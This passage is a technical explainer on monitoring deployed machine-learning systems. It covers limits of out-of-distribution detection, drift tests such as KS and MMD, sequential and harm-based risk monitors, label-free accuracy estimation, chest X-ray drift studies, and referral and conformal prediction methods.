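For example, each pocket on a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets has a probability of 1/37. If the wheel breaks and always stops at 17, each result still has a probability of 1/37 under the fair wheel, so a detector that looks at the probability of one spin cannot detect the fault. Twenty spins would make the fault obvious, but the theorem concerns detectors that judge one input at a time.

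Specifying which foreign inputs matter avoids the limit this theorem sets. A casino that suspects a roulette wheel favors pocket 17 can test for that, but the test would miss a wheel that always stops at 4. Similarly, every score that detects some foreign distributions well fails to detect others.

Perfect detection is also impossible if ordinary and foreign inputs overlap, meaning that the same input could come from either source. If they don't overlap, a perfect density model detects every foreign input, because it gives all of them a density of zero. Zhang and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume no overlap between house numbers and CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions. However, an overlap that small would cause negligible error for a detector with access to both distributions.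 It matters more for a detector that uses only the density of ordinary inputs, because a positive density, unlike a density of zero, depends on how the system records the image.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether an algorithm trained only on familiar, labelled examples can learn both to classify familiar inputs and to flag foreign ones. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, the error approaches the lowest that the chosen family of classifiers allows, and if the same guaranteed rate of improvement holds for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

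For this to be possible, a certain condition has to hold. If α is the weight given to errors on foreign inputs, the lowest combined error must equal

(1 − α) × (lowest error on familiar inputs) + α × (lowest error on foreign inputs)

for every α, where a different classifier may achieve each of the two lowest errors. In other words, a single classifier has to do as well on both kinds of input as two specialists would. The bell curves centred on 0 and 2 fail this test. A program that flags nothing makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on foreign inputs, so the formula gives zero. But the curves overlap, and at α = 0.5 even the best threshold gets 16% wrong.

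Fang and colleagues prove that the task is therefore not learnable if every possible pair of distributions is allowed. Even without overlap, it can remain unlearnable for families of classifiers of limited complexity, provided that they can flag any given input and that there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept. Limited complexity is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning. One way to understand the difference is that a finite set of chest films leaves gaps, and nothing in the films shows whether a gap will later contain more chest films or something foreign.

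Several assumptions avoid these results:

- The number of possible inputs is finite. With no overlap, this makes the task learnable for standard fully connected networks. Every digital image format technically qualifies, but the guarantee concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit. Even small greyscale images have so many possible versions that this is little comfort to a hospital.
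- There are only finitely many possible training distributions, and these satisfy a further compatibility condition.
- The foreign images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) drops the requirement of a single rate for all distributions, which turns several of the negative results positive. The number of examples needed may then depend on distributions the developer doesn't know. Even this weaker kind of learning can fail when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. A knee film in a chest film system is closer to this case than a film of an unseen lung disease is.

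These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to catch every kind of unfamiliar input. They don't show that a particular detector will miss a particular kind, and a developer who can narrow down which unfamiliar inputs to expect may still get good results.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily prevent errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images that had been brightened. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Flagging every image at a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. There is also no obvious brightness at which an image becomes out of distribution.

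On the original images, the classifier was wrong 6.3% of the time, and a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would accept all of those errors because the images are familiar. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of such missed errors by using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector, with two network designs and 27 sets of foreign, altered or attacked images. Even in the tests with images of new classes, where every answer on those images is wrong by definition, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments, and it missed more in the other tests.

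A perfect OOD detector would miss a much larger share of errors in most real systems, where foreign inputs are rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are foreign and the classifier gets all of them wrong, along with 6.3% of the rest. It makes about 6,400 errors, and the detector catches 100 of them, or 1.6%.

Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the model gets it wrong, a clear definition that developers can measure on any labelled test set. It also changes which monitors look best. One of the six methods, which draws boxes around the training features, was clearly the most cautious when judged by errors caught, but not when judged by unfamiliar inputs caught. Excluding training images that the classifier got wrong takes almost no extra work, and it slightly raised the average share of errors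 caught by a simple version of this method, from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss in precision.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Li and colleagues criticise the same detectors for a different reason. They accept the goal of finding inputs from another distribution but argue that common detectors measure something else. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence-based ones measure whether the model has low confidence in its choice among familiar labels. Neither measurement necessarily shows whether the input came from another distribution.

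Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the training task did not require features that distinguish a dog from a cat. The researchers also compared ordinary detectors with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet's, even the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95 with features from a very large pretrained model.

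Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the features, because a nonlinear method might separate features that a linear classifier can't. Their comparison better supports a more modest point, that developers can't choose the best features without knowing what foreign inputs to expect. Choosing the most relevant features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for detecting one foreign collection made detection of others worse.

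Li and colleagues argue that the criticism also applies to ensembles. With unlimited training data, the plausible models would converge, and disagreement between them could no longer reveal unfamiliar inputs.

The two criticisms can lead to opposite verdicts on the same alarm. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers tend to label these photographs with low confidence. Li and colleagues count an alarm on such a photograph as a mistake because the photograph is familiar, but Guérin and colleagues count it as correct if the classifier chose the wrong label.

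The disagreement also affects how to read some of Li and colleagues' evidence. In their test of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, confidence-based detectors missed over 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection from the training data. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly, leaving no errors to detect in those cases.

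Training a model to be unsure about foreign inputs can cause errors. In Li and colleagues' experiments, one such method, Outlier Exposure, improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than ten percentage points. A developer who wants a system to work with a new hospital's scanner may therefore not want it to treat every scan from that scanner as foreign.

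### Why leaving the design domain still matters

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a correct answer isn't enough to make a system safe. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers of safety-critical systems build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Once the system leaves its operational design domain, that argument no longer applies, even if the system's next answer is right.

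Suppose a car built for Europe reads a Chinese speed-limit sign correctly. This is weak evidence that it will read the next one correctly, because nobody tested the car on Chinese signs. If tests show that a model misreads 6.3% of images inside the ODD, engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate that rate or decide not to use the model. They have no such figure for inputs outside the ODD. An alarm for those inputs would warn that the test evidence no longer applies. An error monitor tuned on familiar data may not detect this.

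This is a good argument for monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), but it only partly supports current out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which compare inputs with the training data. A car can cross a border on a road that looks just like those it trained on, and satellite positioning would reveal this better than an image detector. A rare European sign may set off the detector even though the car is still inside its ODD.

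*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes monitors of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. To monitor the internal representation, the paper proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the model relies on are missing, even when the image looks normal and the model is confident. The paper also calls this "out-of-model-scope", although a prediction that fails the check could still be correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) keeps the definition based on the model's performance and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

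### Evidence that would decide between the two aims

The experiments so far can't show whether detecting errors or detecting unfamiliar inputs is better for a given system, because researchers chose the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A fairer test would use a random sample of operational data labeled with the correct answers, including inputs that no monitor flagged. Developers could run an error monitor and an unfamiliarity monitor on this sample and set both to raise the same number of alarms. They could then compare how much harm each would have prevented, rather than only counting errors, because missing a pedestrian is worse than confusing two dog breeds.

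The most informative test would use kinds of input that neither monitor encountered during development. If the error monitor still caught the harmful mistakes, there would be little reason to add an unfamiliarity alarm. If it caught mostly familiar mistakes and missed the new ones, the defenders' argument would be much stronger. If correct answers outside the ODD stay correct as conditions vary, the developer may be able to extend the ODD instead of stopping the system at its edge.

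To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate outside its operational design domain (ODD) is below 1%, a developer needs to test it on about 300 randomly drawn inputs from outside the ODD and see no errors. If one input in 1,000 comes from outside the ODD, the developer has to search through about 300,000 inputs to find them, and can't use the detector under test to do so.

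## Detecting a shift in the whole stream of inputs

The inputs to an AI system can shift even when no single input looks strange. Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients are over 65, and a new care home nearby raises the share to 60%. Every film still resembles thousands in the training data, so a detector that scores films one at a time is unlikely to raise more alarms. But in a batch of 1,000 films, the number from patients over 65 rises from about 400 to about 600, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 30.

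Drift detection compares a batch of operational data with a reference sample. It can't replace a detector for single inputs, because one knee X-ray among 1,000 chest X-rays hardly changes the distribution of the batch.

The developer also has to choose the reference sample. If it is the training data, the test may keep flagging old, harmless differences between that data and the hospital's. Using data from a recent period avoids this but can hide slow changes. If the share of patients over 65 rises by one percentage point a month, and the software compares each month with the one two months before, it only ever finds a difference of two points, even after the share has risen by 24 points over two years.

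### What to compare

Monitoring software can compare the inputs themselves, the model's internal features, its predictions, or the outcomes that show whether the predictions were right.

| Data compared | Example of a shift it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner produces darker images | Many changes don't affect the model's answers |
| Internal features | Films show a new pattern in the lungs | The final layer may ignore the features that changed |
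| Predictions | The program reports pneumonia twice as often | The error rate can rise while the predictions look the same |
| Outcomes | The program misses more pneumonias | Correct answers may arrive late or never |

If doctors redefine a diagnosis, the films, features and predictions all stay the same, and only outcomes can reveal the change.

Tests on features and tests on predictions can also give opposite results. The last layer of a typical classifier computes its raw scores as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W is a matrix and b holds the offsets. A network with 1,024 features and 18 outputs has many directions δ for which Wδ = 0, and adding such a δ to the features changes none of the scores. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues made six changes of this kind to the features of two public chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026). A test on the features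 flagged all six, but a test on the scores flagged none.

They also made the opposite kind of change, adding a fixed amount to the scores of five diseases. With two further models, the test on the scores flagged all four of the larger changes, while the test on the features flagged none. A developer who monitors only features can therefore get alarms about changes that don't affect the output and miss some changes that do affect it.

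### A two-sample test step by step

A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. This probability is the p-value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number per input, such as the program's probability of pneumonia:

1. The software records the probability for each reference film and each new film.
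2. For every value v, it computes F(v), the share of reference films that score v or less, and G(v), the same share for the new films.
3. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two, D = max |F(v) − G(v)|.
4. The software raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.

Suppose five reference films score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, and five new ones score 0.25, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. At v = 0.20, the gap is widest, because three fifths of the reference scores and none of the new ones are at or below that value, so D = 0.6. With five films in each sample, chance produces a gap of at least 0.6 about 36% of the time. Only a complete separation of the two samples would be significant at the 5% level.

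A developer can run a KS test on each of many features, but then has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with 32 features and a significance level of 0.05, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, to count as significant.

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose patients' age and heart size used to rise together and no longer do. If each still has the same distribution as before, neither test would detect the change.

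Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is

(average k between two reference inputs) + (average k between two new inputs) − 2 × (average k between a reference input and a new one)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

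The software can use a permutation test to decide whether an MMD of 0.12 is unusual. It pools the two samples, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. Badea and colleagues repeated this 999 times for each comparison. If 30 of the 999 random divisions gave an MMD of at least 0.12, the p-value would be (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3.1%.

As with a Gaussian process, the developer must choose a kernel with a suitable scale and measure of distance. The computation also grows quickly with sample size, since two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million pairs.

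### How sample size affects the result

For two samples of n inputs each, the 5% threshold for D is approximately 1.358 × √(2/n). This gives 0.19 for samples of 100, 0.06 for samples of 1,000 and 0.019 for samples of 10,000.

Suppose 70% of a hospital's X-rays used to score below 0.3 for pneumonia, and now only 68% do. With 10,000 X-rays in each sample, this gap of two percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm. With 100 X-rays in each, it would have to be nearly ten times as large. A busy hospital could therefore get alarms about trivial changes, and a small clinic could miss serious ones.

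A small p-value means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, and the difference may still be too small to matter. Developers can reduce trivial alarms by deciding in advance how large D must be to matter, and raising an alarm only when D exceeds both that value and the statistical threshold. But the size that matters depends on how the change affects the model's errors, which neither test measures.

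### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an influential early comparison of methods for detecting shift. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then changed the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating and moving them, altering them with adversarial attacks, or removing examples of one class. The shifts varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests and MMD on the raw pixels, on several compressed versions of the images, and on the classifier's output probabilities.

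KS tests on the output probabilities worked best overall. The following figures show how often these tests and KS tests on raw pixels detected a simulated shift.

| New images | Raw pixels | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% |

This is convenient for developers because a classifier already computes these probabilities. The separate KS tests also did about as well as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction. Detection rates varied widely around the averages. With 100 images, the tests on output probabilities found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. Shifts that affected only 10% of the images were hard to find, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a detector for single inputs might work better for these.

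The tests also flagged shifts that did not harm the classifier. The digit collection was supposedly divided at random into training and test images, but the sixes in the two parts slant differently, and the difference was highly significant. In another collection, the reference sample showed 100 objects from one side and the new sample showed them from the other. The tests flagged this too, although the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

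To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell reference images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier's answers on the images the second one most confidently identified as new. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. Someone still has to label those images, and because they are the most unusual ones, the original classifier may be less accurate on them than on the whole batch.

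### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If a hospital runs an independent test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, it should expect about 18 false alarms.

Adding each day's data to the earlier data and testing the combined set doesn't solve this, because each new test is another chance to cross the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with a stream of random zeros and ones. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for the mean, which should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong 10% of the time at any one sample size chosen in advance, but when they recomputed it as the data grew towards 1,000 values, the share of runs in which it had been wrong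 at least once quickly passed 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. A developer might give test i a level of 0.05/2ⁱ, so that the levels never total more than 5%. By the 30th test, the level is about 5 in 100 billion, so strict that the test could detect almost no shift. A slower division, proportional to 1/i², gives the 30th test a far better level of about 3 in 100,000. But Podkopaev and Ramdas found that corrections of this kind still lose a lot of statistical power, because they don't account for how much successive tests overlap.

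Sequential tests avoid the problem by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that resembles betting. Once the correct answer for a new example is known, the software measures how badly the model did, for instance by the size of its error. It then pools the new example with the reference examples and computes p, the share of the pool with errors at least as large as the new example's. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

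The software starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the next value of p, multiplying its capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where it chooses ε as −1, 0 or 1 before p is known. With ε = −1, it bets on small values of p. A p of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. These factors average exactly 1 over all values of p, so no strategy can expect to make money while nothing has changed.

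By Ville's inequality, the capital has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value by luck alone. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being triggered by luck, however long the monitoring lasts. If a shift made the errors larger, so that p was spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the capital would typically reach the alarm level after about 21 examples.

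### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only if the model's performance gets significantly worse. They compare the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, before and after deployment:

1. The developer measures the model's error rate on labelled reference data and computes an upper confidence bound for it.
2. The developer chooses a tolerance, the increase that is still acceptable.
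3. In use, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound on the error rate as correct answers arrive. This bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so frequent checks don't inflate the false alarm rate.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If a model gets 10% of the reference data wrong, the upper bound on its error rate might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor would need strong evidence that the operational error rate is above 17.5%.

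Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points. Moving the digits within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, but motion blur and added zigzag lines did not. To a person, moving the digits looks like the mildest of these changes, so a developer who judged shifts by eye could easily have worried about the wrong ones. With fog on CIFAR-10 images, only the most severe of three levels was consistently harmful.

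When the error rate may change over time, the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long period of good results can delay the alarm. For example, if a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 inputs, the average takes another 6,000 inputs to reach 17.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses this running average to define harm.

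The developer can shorten the delay by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers only the average time until a false alarm. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, that average is at least 1/δ steps, so guaranteeing an average of at least 20,000 steps requires setting δ to 0.005%. Serious shifts should still take less time to find. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is shorter when the model's loss increases more.

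WATCH handles harmless shifts by adjusting the reference sample. If a hospital's patients become younger, the software gives more weight to the reference errors for young patients, so the model's new errors count as unusual only if they are unusual for patients of that age. A second monitor examines only the inputs and starts this adjustment when their mix changes. If both monitors raise an alarm, the likely cause is a change in the inputs too extreme for the adjustment to handle. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

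Prinster and colleagues tried this on three sets of tabular data in which that relationship changed. With at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 examples to detect the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. The comparison somewhat favours WATCH, because WATCH only has to detect any unexpected change in the errors, whereas the other test has to show that performance got worse. WATCH's guarantee depends on estimating the weights correctly. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that the general theorem needs, but Prinster and colleagues state that the setting they tested satisfies it.

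Both methods need correct answers. If a hospital confirms diagnoses six weeks after the X-ray, an alarm based on those diagnoses comes at least six weeks after the shift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A monitor could warn sooner if it could estimate accuracy from the inputs and predictions alone. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, but this tends to be too high after a shift because calibration usually gets worse. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

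1. The developer measures the model's accuracy on labelled validation data, say 90%.
2. The developer finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the validation inputs exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. In use, the software counts how many new inputs exceed 0.62. If 75% do, it estimates that the model is 75% accurate.

The estimate is correct as long as the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones.

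Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on many kinds of shift. These are some of the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The ATC version shown uses a score based on the entropy of all the probabilities instead of the top probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
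| Simulated damage to ImageNet photographs | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the classes stay the same but contain kinds of animal that the model never trained on, as if a class called "dog" now included new breeds. ATC was still the best method there, but an error of 11 points could hide a serious failure, so the estimate is least reliable for the unfamiliar inputs where a developer most needs it.

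Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. Unlabelled data can reveal p(x), the distribution of the inputs, but accuracy also depends on p(y|x), how likely each label is for a given input. Unless we assume something about how the data changed, many versions of p(y|x) fit the same inputs.

An example with chest X-rays shows why. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on the films of 90% of those with pneumonia and 30% of the others. A program that reports pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow is right 80% of the time. Next month, the share of films with a shadow rises from 60% to 84%. Two explanations fit the new films equally well.

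| | Films with a shadow mean the same as before | Pneumonia has become more common |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | 75% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia | 90% of patients with pneumonia have a shadow |
| Shadow and pneumonia, per 1,000 films | 630 | 810 |
| Shadow, no pneumonia | 210 | 30 |
| No shadow, pneumonia | 20 | 90 |
| No shadow, no pneumonia | 140 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 88% |

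The first explanation is a covariate shift and the second is a label shift. Under both, the program receives 840 films with a shadow and 160 without, and its answers and confidence are the same. Any method that uses only this information must produce the same estimate for both, so it is wrong for at least one. More films or a better model of the inputs would not help.

Outside knowledge can help, since a label shift is more plausible if the new month falls during flu season. A small number of labels can also answer the question. If doctors check 200 randomly chosen films, the 95% margin of error is about five or six percentage points either way, which is normally enough to distinguish 77% from 88%.

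ATC assumes that the threshold found on the validation data still balances the two kinds of mistake after the shift. A developer can't verify this without labels. The safest use of such an estimate is deciding when to collect labels, not replacing them.

### Drift and accuracy in hospital X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined whether drift test results changed along with performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier reported 14 findings, and MMD tests compared its outputs, the features from a separate image network, or both combined.

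The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 provided a natural test. A previously uncommon pattern became frequent in films, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 films from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one. The combined drift test detected the change after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC stayed almost the same.

The stable AUROC is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The labels covered the classifier's 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19 itself, so the score did not measure whether the program recognised it. AUROC also measures only how well the model ranks films, so it can stay constant while a fixed alarm threshold produces many more errors. However, Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so some could have fallen below 5% by chance.

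Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient population, with 4,000 films in each sample. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference, which could mean that a hospital's monitor protects some groups of patients better than others.

Sample size mattered here too. When male patients were added, the test with 4,000 films reached the 5% significance level at a 40% increase, and the test with 500 films never did. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

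In the simulated shifts between hospital sites that Kore and colleagues examined in detail, the average performance measures changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, so an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one. Tracking each finding separately reveals more, but it is noisy and creates many more chances for false alarms.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes another radiology model, which checks feeding tubes on X-rays. Its AUC did fall when a KS-based test detected drift, which happened when the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's machines, from patients of different ages or from the emergency department. The models had been trained on a narrow group of images, such as those of patients aged 62 to 76, so these abrupt changes were more likely to harm performance than a gradual change in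 a varied population.

Badea and colleagues tested the relationship more systematically, using 30 simulated changes to image quality, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. Their two main models had macro-average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. The test on internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the combinations of model and change, and the test on output scores did so for 52%.

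They then checked which signals predicted how much each change hurt the models. They first measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Estimates based on the average change in predicted probabilities had a typical error of 0.007, about half that of a baseline that always predicted the average increase. The feature-based signals did no better than the baseline. But when they measured harm by the fall in AUC, an MMD test on the features gave the best estimates, and the change in predicted probabilities did worse than the baseline.

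The developer therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing a signal. A fall in AUC is a direct concern for a program that sorts a radiologist's queue, while the Brier score is more relevant for one whose probabilities doctors use to decide on treatment. Simulated blur and noise may also differ from the changes a hospital encounters, so the 97% and 52% are not estimates of how many alarms it would get.

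### What makes monitoring difficult in practice

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and companies. They report that best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology are still at an early stage.

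Their list of challenges includes detecting drift. Practitioners also described too little sharing of information about data, model components and incidents, trouble hiring staff with the right skills, and difficulty keeping logs across systems that run in many places. Missing information about data affects drift tests. For example, a hospital that buys a program without access to its training data has to build a reference sample from its own films.

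The survey lists how often to monitor as an open question. A sequential test removes the statistical penalty for checking often, but someone still has to investigate the alarms. The survey particularly emphasizes generative AI, where correct answers can be harder to define than for a chest X-ray program. A long written reply may be partly right, or several replies may be acceptable.

Kore and colleagues explain that correct answers are hard to get in medicine because a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months to confirm, and paying experts to label images is expensive. Hospitals can use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, as Kore and colleagues did, but a shift can affect those labels too. If doctors start to write differently about a group of patients, the software may mislabel their films, and the measured accuracy will be wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

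Labels from a regular audit can also mislead if the mix of patients changes. Suppose a program is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and nine in ten patients are men. The hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month and finds an accuracy of about 91%. If nine in ten patients are later women and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still find about 91%, although the true accuracy has fallen to about 81%. A drift test on the patients' records would show that the audit sample no longer matches the patients.

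## What a system can do after a warning

When an X-ray program flags a film, the hospital still has to handle the film. Hodge and colleagues treat this as part of deployment. An update strategy sets out the immediate action for each alert, how to judge its impact, and how to fix the cause. The main options have different requirements.

| Response | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The program returns no finding | A safe outcome when there is no answer |
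| Ask a person | A radiologist reads the film | Enough people, with the time and information to do better than the system |
| Use another sensor | A car relies on radar in fog | A sensor that fails for different reasons |
| Enter a fallback | A car slows down and pulls over | A simpler mode that works in the conditions that caused the warning |
| Narrow the permitted conditions | A taxi fleet avoids some roads in heavy rain | Knowledge of the conditions before the system reaches them |
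| Adapt or retrain | Developers fit the model to a new scanner | Data from the new conditions, and correct labels to check the result |

All of these responses take time. A film can wait for an hour, but a car at 40 mph that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared travels about 53 metres before it stops. If the warning comes 30 metres before an obstacle, the car has to brake much harder, and there is no time to ask anyone. In the crashes behind the Tesla investigation, any alert came immediately before impact, too late for the driver to act as a fallback.

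### Chow's rule

Whether to refer a case to a person depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the program's best answer is wrong, e the cost of an error and r the cost of a referral. If a correct answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of pe, and referral is cheaper when

pe > r, or p > r/e

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If a referral costs 1 and an error costs 10, the threshold is 0.1. A film with a 6% probability of error has an expected cost of 0.6, so the program should report it. At 25% the expected cost is 2.5, so a radiologist should read the film.

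The simple version assumes the radiologist is always right. If radiologists misread a share h of referred films, the expected loss from a referral is r + he and the threshold becomes r/e + h. With r/e at 10% and h at 5%, the program should keep any film whose probability of error is below 15%.

It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 100 for missing a collapsed lung, 5 for falsely reporting one, and 1 for referring the film to a radiologist. For a film with a 3% probability of a collapsed lung, the expected penalty is 3 for reporting "normal" and 4.85 for reporting "collapsed lung". The film should therefore go to a radiologist, even though "normal" is 97% likely to be right.

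The rule depends on the true probability of error, but the program has only its own estimate, which can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it estimates a 2% probability of error for each film from a new scanner but gets 30% of them wrong. Since 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.1, it refers none of them. The expected cost is 10 × 0.30 = 3 per film, not the 0.2 implied by the program's estimate. Referring every film would have cost 1 per film.

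A drift test can help even if nobody can tell which films are affected. If a share s of the films have an expected cost of 3 and the rest have an expected cost of 0.2, the average cost exceeds 1 once s is above about 29%. Sending every film to a radiologist, at a cost of 1 each, then has a lower expected cost until the developer fixes the problem.

Alarms from a detector for single inputs need the same calculation. In the earlier example, where one film in 1,000 was foreign, fewer than 2% of the alarms were real. If the program gets all the foreign films wrong and 2% of the others, it is wrong on about 4% of the films that the detector flags. If a referral costs 1 and an error costs 10, the threshold is 10%, so referring the flagged films isn't worthwhile. If an error costs 50, the threshold falls to 2% and all the flagged films should go to a radiologist. Whether a detector is useful therefore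 depends on the costs in a given task as well as on its error rates.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of relying on a program's stated probabilities, a developer can measure how wrong they tend to be and allow for it. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), does this by returning a set of labels instead of one. In its most common form it works as follows:

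1. The developer sets aside n labelled films that played no part in training.
2. For each one, the program computes a score, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A high score means that the program did badly.
3. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. Call this score q.
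4. For a new film, the program returns every label whose score would be at most q.

With 99 films and a permitted miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.85, the program returns every label with a probability of at least 15%. A film with 60% for pneumonia, 30% for normal and 10% for a collapsed lung gets the set {pneumonia, normal}, and the hospital can refer the film because the set has more than one label. A film with 97% for normal gets a single label.

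The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than q. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad model produces larger sets.

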